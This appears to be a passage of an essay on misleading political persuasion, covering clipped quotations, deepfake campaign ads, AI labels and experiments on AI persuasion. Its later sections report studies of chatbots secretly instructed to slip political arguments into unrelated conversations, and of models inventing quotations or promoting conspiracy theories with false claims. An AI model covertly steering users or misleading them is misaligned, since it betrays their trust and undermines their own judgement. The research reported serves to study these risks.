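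Republicans also quote each other out of context. *Ad in Texas GOP Runoff Attacks Cornyn on Immigration, Islam* (Spencer, 2026) describes an ad from the party's Senate primary in Texas that did this with a 2021 remark by Senator John Cornyn.

Some cuts are less misleading. Another clip in an anti-Talarico ad has him saying "I love the trans children". According to the Dallas Observer, an interviewer had asked him to name something he loved other than family or friends, and he named the trans children who had come to the State Capitol the day before to speak up for themselves. The cut turns praise for particular visitors into an odd general declaration, which distorts his tone a good deal but his opinion much less.

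Draft D is worse than either Talarico clip. Paxton's ad kept half of Talarico's view, since he does want a welcome mat, but draft D keeps none of Lind's, since Lind mentioned cutting patrols only to reject the idea. Draft D also fails the test for omissions, because the missing clause refutes what readers would conclude from the quotation, and hardly any of them will have heard the original answer.

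The challenger might reply that "could" only means a cut is possible, and that a mayor who mentions an option has at least thought about it. But the full sentence would support that point just as well, and the challenger won't print it because it makes Lind look like a defender of the patrols.

Small repairs, such as adding an ellipsis after "patrols", don't help much. Readers would know that something is missing, but they couldn't guess that it was a rejection. The challenger should drop the quotation. If Lind's budget did reduce patrols, the leaflet can give the number of patrols before and after.

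### The Masson test

In 1983, The New Yorker published Janet Malcolm's profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson. Masson sued for libel over six passages in quotation marks, none of which matched anything in more than 40 hours of taped interviews. As a public figure, he had to prove that Malcolm knew the quotations were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The court therefore had to decide when an altered quotation counts as false.

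The U.S. Supreme Court held that deliberately altering a quotation counts as a knowing falsehood only if it causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Masson had argued that any deliberate change beyond grammar and syntax should count, but the justices found this too strict because reporters who work from notes often have to reconstruct what people said. They also rejected the appeals court's rule, which protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of the speaker's remarks, because it would let journalists put words in people's mouths.

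The justices then compared the six passages with the tapes. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he changed his middle name because "it sounded better", while on tape he said he "just liked it". The justices found no material difference. In another passage, Malcolm quoted him as saying that two senior colleagues had treated him as an "intellectual gigolo". On tape he had said only that he was too junior for important analysts to be seen with him. A jury could find that the printed phrase meant something much worse, that he traded his intellectual integrity for gain.

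In the passage most like draft D, Malcolm cut part of what Masson had said. She quoted him as saying that Kurt Eissler, the head of the Sigmund Freud Archives, had asked him to keep quiet about his dismissal because it was the honourable thing to do, and that Eissler "had the wrong man". On the tape, Masson said Eissler had also suggested that silence would save face and might get Masson his job back. Leaving out those inducements made Masson seem to have refused to behave honourably, when he had turned down a deal. The justices thought a jury could find this difference material too.

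Justice White, who dissented in part, argued for a stricter rule, under which writers who knowingly attribute words to someone who never spoke them have published a falsehood, however small the change. He complained that under the majority's test a reporter "may lie a little, but not too much". White's rule is a good one for campaigns, since anyone unsure of the exact words can leave out the quotation marks. But draft D would pass a rule about wording alone, because Lind did say those five words. The majority recognised that an exact quotation can distort meaning when it is out of context, so a campaign also needs a rule about meaning.

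The Masson test falls short as a standard for campaigns in several ways. It is only one part of a libel claim, and Lind would also have to show damage to reputation. Wanting to cut patrols is an ordinary position on a budget, so draft D could mislead thousands of voters without defaming anyone. Recklessness in libel law requires serious doubts about whether a statement is true, so a volunteer who sent the draft to the printer without reading it might not be liable. Masson himself lost. The jury at the second trial after the Supreme Court's decision found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but not reckless, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

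The justices counted what a statement's "manner" of expression conveys as part of its meaning, which ought to cover a sneer invented in a deepfake. But to show that the sneer changes the meaning, someone has to establish how the person really sounded, and a printed interview doesn't record that. The justices also accepted that readers may not take quotations literally in a work that presents itself as docudrama, and a campaign could argue that an AI label has the same effect.

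### The Schumer deepfake

In October 2025, during a federal government shutdown, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told the political news site Punchbowl News in an interview, "Every day gets better for us." The site published the remark only as text. On October 17, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which runs the party's Senate campaigns, released a 30-second ad in which a deepfake of Schumer speaks the line. According to NOTUS, the ad had almost 500,000 views on X by that afternoon, while the committee's earlier AI ads had drawn only a few thousand.

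The sponsor defended the ad by saying the quotation was real. "These are Chuck Schumer's own words," the committee's spokeswoman, Joanna Rodriguez, says in NPR's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025). She added that the video let voters see and hear how proud Schumer was of the shutdown. The committee also pointed out that the ad carried an AI disclaimer.

Schumer used "better" to describe his party's political position. In the interview, he was explaining why he thought Democrats were winning the political argument. He said they had known health care would be the main issue and had prepared for it, while Republicans had expected them to give in within a day or two. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes more of the conversation, in which he called the shutdown "still a hard fight" and said Democrats were doing better "as the message sinks in".

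Voters might still think it callous to talk this way while federal workers were missing paychecks, and Republicans could make that argument without AI. The Senate Republican Leader's *As Democrats’ Government Shutdown Drags On, Leader Schumer and Progressives Celebrate* (2025) quotes the line exactly and names the interview it came from. The headline is harsh, but readers can tell that "celebrate" is the Republicans' word and the quotation is Schumer's.

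Even in text, the quotation soon changed slightly. In a transcript, the Senate Republican Leader (2025) tells an interviewer that Schumer "actually said" the words "Every day, this is getting better for us." The added "this" could suggest that the shutdown itself was improving. The change would probably pass the Masson test, but it shows that people misquote each other without help from AI.

The deepfake made much larger changes. In the transcript that the NRSC published, a narrator says that Schumer thinks "playing with American's livelihoods is just a game" and introduces the line as his answer to a question about the shutdown. The fake Schumer repeats the line, which makes a single remark sound like a slogan. The narrator asks, "Really Chuck, how's that?" and real news clips follow, about military families in line and control towers shutting down. In this context, Schumer seems to be saying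 that other people's hardship is what gets better every day.

At the end of the ad, the narrator says that the shutdown is making things worse and that "Democrats love it". The Associated Press (2025) points out that the ad closes on an AI-generated close-up of Schumer grinning widely. The dispute is over whether he was pleased about the shutdown or just confident of winning. The ad's only visual evidence on that point is an expression that the committee generated.

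Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies manipulated media, told NPR that the committee could have put the quotation over a picture of Schumer, as campaigns often do. That would have been one-sided but legitimate. The deepfake ad is manipulative, even though Schumer said every word, because it presents an added tone of voice as his. An impressionist reading the line would also add a tone, but the audience would know it was the performer's.

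### Invented words in the 2026 campaign

The NRSC used a similar method in March 2026 with Talarico's old social media posts. The Express Tribune describes a fake Talarico beaming in front of a Texas flag as he reads them aloud. The posts are real, but the NRSC's transcript also has him adding comments such as "So true, so true" and "Oh, I love this one too!" These invented lines make him look smug and suggest that he still fully stands by the posts.

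The ad also contains a clipped quotation. Talarico had written that "radicalized white men" were the greatest domestic terrorist threat in the country. After the fake Talarico reads this out, another voice repeats just "White men". In its press release, the committee also drops "radicalized" and says he called white men the greatest threat, which changes a claim about extremists into one about tens of millions of people.

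In September, Paxton's campaign released an ad called "King James", in which a fake Talarico delivers a sermon that Talarico never gave. The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026) traces several of the sermon's lines to things he had said.

| Line in the ad | What Talarico had said |
|---|---|
| "In the beginning, God was nonbinary" | That God is nonbinary, by which he later said he meant that God transcends gender |
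| God created six genders | Remarks in a 2021 legislative debate about chromosomal variations and the complexity of biological sex |
| "A Christian who hates Christianity" | These words, along with an explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus' teachings so radical |

Gore (2026), in *Paxton's AI-Heavy Ad Leaves Out Context of Talarico Remarks About Christianity*, likewise found real statements in the ad, some without their context. Paxton's campaign could therefore offer some defence of each line separately, but the sermon as a whole is harder to defend. It arranges the fragments as a parody of Genesis, and the fake Talarico recites them while defacing a Bible with a crayon. Viewers could reasonably conclude that Talarico mocks scripture, though none of his original remarks shows him doing so.

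In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, suggests that Paxton would have done better just to present the quotations. Many Texans would have disliked "God is nonbinary" even with the explanation attached.

Stacy Garrity, the Republican opponent of Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, released an ad featuring a fake Shapiro. Solender (2026) reports in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* that the fake Shapiro says the ad "was created with AI, thanks to big, beautiful data centers", then says he fast-tracked data centers in the state "right after they handed me $5 million in political contributions". A spokesman for Shapiro called the ad dishonest.

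Because the fake Shapiro says he is AI, few attentive viewers will think the governor recorded this speech. But it contains a factual claim about money and timing, presented as a confession by the person with the least reason to make it. A viewer who knows the voice is fake may still come away believing that Shapiro traded approvals for donations and more or less admits it. If Garrity had made the accusation in her own voice, viewers would have recognised it as an opponent's charge and might have wanted evidence.

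Front Line Action made an ad about Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, that includes a generated family photograph of him with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. Another scene shows El-Sayed playing a board game with his half-sister and Piker, using cards that include "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group offered a broader defence, telling CNN that the ad was "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements" and in reporting and records about him and people associated with or supporting his campaign.

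That defence is too broad. Almost every candidate has supporters who have said something appalling, and a campaign may fairly ask the candidate about it. But putting the words on a card in the candidate's game suggests that he shares the view. Viewers also can't tell from "grounded in" which cards, if any, correspond to something El-Sayed said himself. The group could fix this by printing each statement's speaker and source.

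This resembles the "rational interpretation" defence that the Supreme Court refused to accept for quotations. The group has a stronger case in one respect, because nobody would mistake a card game for a transcript. Whether that is enough depends on the effect obviously artificial images have on people's beliefs.

### Satire and obviously artificial images

For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India about political uses of AI. The Indian interviewees, who spoke in June 2024, just after a national election, included political consultants, influencers and advertisers who used AI to make political material. Many of these creators made their use of AI obvious, partly because they feared defamation charges or damage to their reputations.

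They didn't think this made the material less persuasive. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making an image of a candidate "more cartoony" so nobody would mistake it for a photograph. In his view, people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real", and the message reached them anyway.

This helps explain why people make obvious fakes, but it is weak evidence of the fakes' effects. Consultants have an interest in believing their work succeeds, and the researchers didn't measure viewers' beliefs. Shrivastav's image was also flattering, and persuading people isn't the same as misleading them. Still, his account suggests that an obvious fake can influence what viewers believe about a candidate's character, even though it shouldn't convince them that the event happened.

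In an ad by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity, a fake Talarico, dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*, sings that "changing the gender of all your offspring" is one of his favourite things. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the ad misstates his position, since he had said in an interview that he opposes gender reassignment surgery for minors. Viewers are unlikely to think he filmed the ad, but they may still believe he supports what the song describes.

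Another ad by the same group shows him rolling out a mat that says "Everybody is welcome" while men with tattoos and guns cheer. It repeats the clipped border quotation in cartoon form, again leaving out the lock.

Satire exaggerates, so we can't object to it just because it isn't literally true. A better check is to state the joke's message about the candidate plainly and ask whether the record supports it. In New York, the Republican Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor released an AI ad in which the Tooth Fairy can't afford to leave children any money under Governor Kathy Hochul. Its message is that living in New York has become too expensive and Hochul is to blame. People can argue about that, but the ad doesn't give them a false belief about anything she said or did. The message of the *Sound of Music* ad is that Talarico wants to change every child's gender, which is false.

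### What a label repairs

An "AI generated" label can correct the belief that a camera recorded the scene, if viewers notice it. The label on the Schumer footage was small, transparent and in the bottom corner, and Farid doubted that people scrolling through social media would find it clear. The El-Sayed ad had a better disclosure, with both a written and a spoken notice.

People who do notice a label can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The label didn't distinguish Schumer's real words from his fake face, so a careful viewer might well decide that he never said the line. A label reading "Schumer said this in a print interview; the video is AI-generated" would have prevented that mistake, though it wouldn't have corrected the impression left by the grin.

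Experiments give some reason to doubt that labels undo such impressions. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants kept relying on the confession after being warned that the video was fake, including some who said they believed the warning. The researchers couldn't completely rule out that the task's design explained this. The person in the video was also a stranger, and voters who already have firm views about a politician may be harder to influence.

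Like Walker, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative feelings even in people who know the footage is synthetic. That would explain how a label could correct viewers' beliefs about the video without changing how they feel about the candidate.

Labels on AI-written text do even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, though nearly everyone believed them. That may be reasonable, because a good argument is just as good when a machine writes it. But if a label told voters that AI wrote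 draft D, they still wouldn't know about the missing half-sentence.

Labels could help more by discouraging campaigns from making deepfakes. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) points to voters' distrust of AI and suggests that AI ads may hurt the candidates they support. A sponsor who has to admit using AI may decide that the ad isn't worth making.

A missing label is little evidence that an ad is real, since most of the AI ads that researchers counted in 2026 had none. Politicians can also exploit this uncertainty to disown real recordings. Nate Persily of Stanford tells Walker that his main worry is people dismissing something real as a deepfake. If someone had filmed Lind promising to cut patrols, Lind could now claim that the video was made with AI.

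### Misquotation by accident

A campaign using a language model can misquote its opponent even when it intends to be accurate. The model writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, including inside quotation marks. Current models can reproduce a passage accurately when it is in their input. But if a user asks for a damaging remark by Lind without supplying a source, a model that can't search for one may invent something Lind might plausibly have said.

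Errors can also build up over several steps. A model might turn an hour-long interview into notes that paraphrase some of the answers. When the user later asks for "three strong quotes" from the notes, the model may put quotation marks around its own paraphrase. By then, the user may no longer have the interview open to check the quotes against.

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed AI-generated quotations to a software developer. The reporter said he had tried to use AI tools to extract the developer's exact words from a blog post, but had ended up with a paraphrase.

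The best-known measure of how often AI assistants misquote sources comes from *Representation of BBC News content in AI assistants*, which the BBC published in February 2025. The BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and had journalists check the answers. The journalists found that 13% of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or didn't appear in the article.

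A larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, followed in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants, and found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of them and a major problem with accuracy in 20%. These figures cover every sort of error, so we can't tell from them how many quotations were wrong. There was some sign of progress, as the share of answers to the BBC with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in the earlier study.

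The 13% figure is probably too high for a careful user today. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, and a campaign can paste the source into its brief, which should make copying errors much rarer. The figure also lacks a human comparison, and people misquote too, as in Malcolm's profile and the Republican leader's version of Schumer's remark.

Even a low error rate matters when a campaign produces a lot of text. Suppose each quotation has a 13% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A leaflet with five quotations then has about a 50% chance of containing at least one error. If the error rate per quotation is 1%, the leaflet's chance falls to about 5%, and a user could easily check all five quotations by hand. But at the same rate, a campaign that sends 1,000 variants, each with a different quotation, should expect about ten of them to misquote someone.

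Draft D could also have come about by accident. Suppose the designer has room for only five words beside Lind's photograph, and the user asks the tool to shorten the quotation to fit. "We could cut night patrols" is five words, all of them in the source, so software that matches quotations against their sources would find nothing wrong. The user would notice the problem straight away if the tool showed the full sentence next to the shortened one.

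## Whether AI-written messages persuade by informing

Someone who makes or uses a drafting tool could accept everything said so far about fear, paltering and clipped quotations, and still argue that such cases are exceptions. AI usually changes minds, they might say, by telling people things they didn't know. Their argument has three steps:

1. AI-written messages persuade mainly by supplying information.
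2. Supplying information respects people's judgement, because they can weigh it for themselves.
3. Influence that respects people's judgement isn't manipulation.

If AI-written messages persuade mostly by giving people information they can weigh for themselves, then AI persuasion is mostly not manipulation. Experiments give fairly strong support to the idea that the messages persuade mostly through information, but much less to the idea that people can weigh it for themselves.

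### Evidence that facts do the persuading

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid almost 77,000 British adults to exchange written messages about politics with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

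The researchers picked one of eight instructions at random for each conversation. When told only to be as persuasive as possible, the model moved people 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling it to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, or 27% more. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out people's experiences. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

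Training made a difference too. In one method, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one it scored as most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two freely available models, and the chosen replies contained more factual claims. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, more than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated that 100 times as much computing power would add. Across all the conditions, differences in the number of factual claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect.

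Hause Lin and colleagues got a similar result when they tested messages about candidates. In their experiment, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Lin's team looked for 27 rhetorical strategies in the models' messages and found that supplying facts was among the best predictors of persuasion. Emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive.

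For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to compete with AI. The debaters chose the ten policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, and the AI led them by 4.1 points. When the researchers also limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead fell to 0.0 points (95% interval from -1.7 to 1.6). The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

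AI's advantage over the debaters therefore seems to come from saying more. But the restriction removed words, examples and repetition along with the claims, so the result doesn't prove that facts caused the persuasion. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words, though this is only a correlation.

A cleaner test removes the facts and leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had 1,290 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it, and varied one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers revealed its aim beforehand, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform instead of persuade, or roughly halved the length of its replies. Only an instruction to persuade without evidence or reasoning substantially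 weakened the effect. In a second experiment, a single tailored message also reduced belief. Deference to machines doesn't explain the result, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found no significant difference when they introduced the AI as a human expert.

Conspiracy theories are a favourable subject for this kind of test because believers are usually wrong about a matter of fact, whereas facts alone can't settle a question like whether to raise the minimum wage.

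A large study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), gave newer models the same instruction to supply facts and found no overall gain in persuasion. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models much less so. With GPT-4.1, the share of participants whom the conversation won over fell from 17% to 13%. This is limited evidence against the importance of facts, because the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words per conversation, and those with the plain instruction may have supplied plenty of facts anyway.

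Facts may also matter less when the aim is to get people to do something. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI compete with professional fundraisers to persuade participants to donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The AI was told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, but participants also rated it well ahead of the fundraisers at getting them to plan a donation and at building up from small commitments to larger ones.

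In conversations, AI probably changes political opinions mainly by supplying information. This is less certain for the kind of text that the Alder City challenger wants to print.

### From conversations to leaflets

Several experiments used fixed text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word message instead of a conversation. Messages written by GPT-4o moved participants 6.1 points, and those written by GPT-4.5 moved them 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved participants about three points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for conversation. In its experiments on immigration and schools, a generic message, a message tailored to the reader and two kinds of six-turn conversation all moved views by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The messages in the labelling experiment by Gallegos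 and colleagues moved views by almost ten points.

Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* describes three surveys in which Robb Willer's team compared AI-written messages with human-written ones on policies such as gun control and a carbon tax. The AI messages were about as persuasive as the human ones, and their effects were fairly small. Readers didn't know who had written each message, but they saw stories and personal experience as strengths of the human messages, and logic and clear facts as strengths of the AI messages.

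The human messages did better than one would expect if only facts persuaded people. In a short text, a good story seems to persuade about as well as good figures. Draft A of the Alder City leaflet has both, so it may be the challenger's best option on effectiveness alone.

Comparisons between AI and campaign advertising are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that a conversation with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for AI and 5.9 for a video. The researchers adjusted the 5.9 figure from an earlier experiment's result because a technical fault had left the minimum-wage video blank. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, and viewers didn't have to reply. The AI's advantage may therefore come from holding attention for longer, which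 an AI-written leaflet wouldn't do.

A larger problem is that all these experiments showed the message to people who had signed up to read it. In a real campaign, people may only glance at a leaflet before throwing it away, and the leaflet also competes with the other side's.

The effects also fade. About a third of the effect on candidate support in Lin's experiment remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A leaflet that arrives a week before the vote has less time to lose its effect than one that arrives in spring.

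### Persuasive claims that are false

Giving people information hardly respects their judgement if the information is wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from their conversations, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as more accurate than not. But the changes that made AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

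Instructing the models to supply facts made their claims less accurate. It cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for one version of GPT-4o and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the studies. The share was also 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for its predecessor. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of under six claims and 16%. This means a conversation contained six or seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

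Lin's team told its models to stick to the facts. Most of the models' claims were accurate, but Vargiu and Nai report that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The pattern held across countries and models, and Vargiu and Nai suggest that it reflects imbalances in what the models "know". The finding concerns the models' output, not the honesty of right-leaning campaigns. A conservative campaign may therefore have to correct more errors in its AI drafts than its opponents do.

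The inaccurate claims could be a by-product of making more claims, without making the messages more persuasive. To test this, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model with the standard instruction to supply facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a difference to show how much inaccurate claims help.

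### Whether people can tell true claims from false ones

A better test compares AI arguing for true conclusions with AI arguing for false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked almost 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against the theory. An automated check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

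The table gives changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
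| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 |

AI was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, except where the researchers required accuracy. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI that misled them as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

The truth did have some advantages. In that experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers corrected the false claims immediately afterwards, belief fell below its starting level. People were also much less willing to post online a conspiracy theory they had just come to believe than a rebuttal of one.

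Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When they found out the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, which most voters also lack, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%. Arguing for the truth helped to persuade people only when they were already very confident of their answer.

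In the experiments on political conversations that included the debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot.

### Too many facts, all from one side

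The unrestricted AI in those experiments made about 37 factual claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people, but can't distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

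If people are mostly counting the facts in a message, the number of facts persuades them, rather than the reasons those facts provide. An experiment could test this by giving some people 10 strong claims and others the same 10 plus 20 weak ones.

Claims in a leaflet are easier to check than claims in a conversation, because a leaflet has room for only a few and readers can keep it and look them up. The Alder City drafts contain at most three figures each.

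Accuracy and brevity still don't help when all the facts come from one side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points even when instructed to use only accurate claims. In their first three experiments, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The AI was paltering, and the participants were in the same position as the trusting reader of the three hand-picked indicators.

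The argument fails because informing people doesn't necessarily respect their judgement. People can't assess false claims they have no way of spotting, or facts the message omits. A rule that approved messages for being informative would wrongly pass draft B, which consists of one correct statistic, and wrongly flag the burglary victim's story in draft A.

Defenders of AI persuasion can make a better argument by comparing it with what it replaces. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading, and that some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders. A voter who talks to an accurate but one-sided chatbot instead of watching an attack ad may well end up better informed. The chatbot would then be an improvement, though it could still be manipulative.

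Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate removed roughly two-thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories and left its power to correct them almost intact. This was partly because in 15% of the conversations the model didn't argue for the theory at all, and often ended up arguing against it once it started listing facts. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories it was asked to promote, even without an instruction to be accurate and with explicit permission to invent evidence, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether AI persuasion informs or misleads people therefore depends a good deal on how developers train the models and what users ask for.

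### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all these experiments, people had agreed to talk about politics or a conspiracy theory. Many critics worry more about a chatbot that slips political arguments into conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built such a chatbot and tested it on voters in California, Florida and South Dakota (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

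The 3,160 participants first used an ordinary chatbot for four weeks, for tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only where the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Another group kept the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

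Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on the policy, hidden persuasion would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which they couldn't distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secret version had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%.

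The chatbot had few openings to make hidden arguments, but that explains only part of the gap. Among people who received at least one hidden argument, the estimated effect was 0.068, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more arguments but weren't persuaded more. The hidden mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation.

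These results count against the view that hidden influence is the main danger. People in the open conversation could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, yet their views changed far more. Telling people about the AI's aim made little difference in the *Just the Facts* experiment either. Philosophers such as Susser, who define manipulation as hidden influence, could fairly reply that they never claimed it works well, and that a failed attempt to manipulate someone is still wrong. But anyone deciding where to put safeguards has to consider how much harm each kind of influence does.

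This conclusion has limits. The experiment compared a passing mention with a full argument, so it doesn't show that secrecy itself weakens persuasion. When the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had been similarly instructed to speak well of social media, views moved by 0.168 standard deviations. A slanted chatbot can evidently persuade people who set out to discuss the subject with it. A shift of one percentage point could also decide a close election, and a large AI company has many more users than this study had participants.

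Although the chatbot's slant was hidden, its users were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would risk losing customers.

A message can be open about its aim and still hide important facts. Drafts B and D openly ask for votes, yet B omits the 2019 figure and D omits half of Lind's sentence. The field experiment tested a chatbot that concealed its purpose, so it provides little evidence about the danger of concealing facts. The conspiracy experiments suggest that this danger is considerable.

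### A short warning

If people don't notice one-sided information, telling them to expect it might help. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested this with 3,208 Americans in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Before talking to an AI that would argue about housing or one of 15 other political questions, some participants read a short paragraph. It explained that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

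The warning cut the AI's effect on people's views by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 59%. It didn't significantly reduce their trust in AI in general. Some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

This seems to conflict with the *Just the Facts* experiment, in which announcing the AI's aim didn't protect people's beliefs. The difference in topics may explain the conflict, since an AI has stronger evidence against a conspiracy theory than on either side of a housing dispute. Or the warning may have helped by alerting people that the evidence could have been selected. That gives them a reason to discount it, as the wary reader of the three indicators did, while knowing only that someone wants to persuade them doesn't tell them what is wrong with the evidence. Nobody has yet tested the parts of the warning separately.

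Orchinik and Rand's warning halved persuasion, but that doesn't show it halved manipulation. They didn't measure whether it made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones, and it may only have made them harder to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that people who saw a chatbot as politically biased were less persuaded by it, even though it argued for the consensus among academic economists and was instructed not to invent evidence. A warning that works this way would also make true claims less persuasive to voters.

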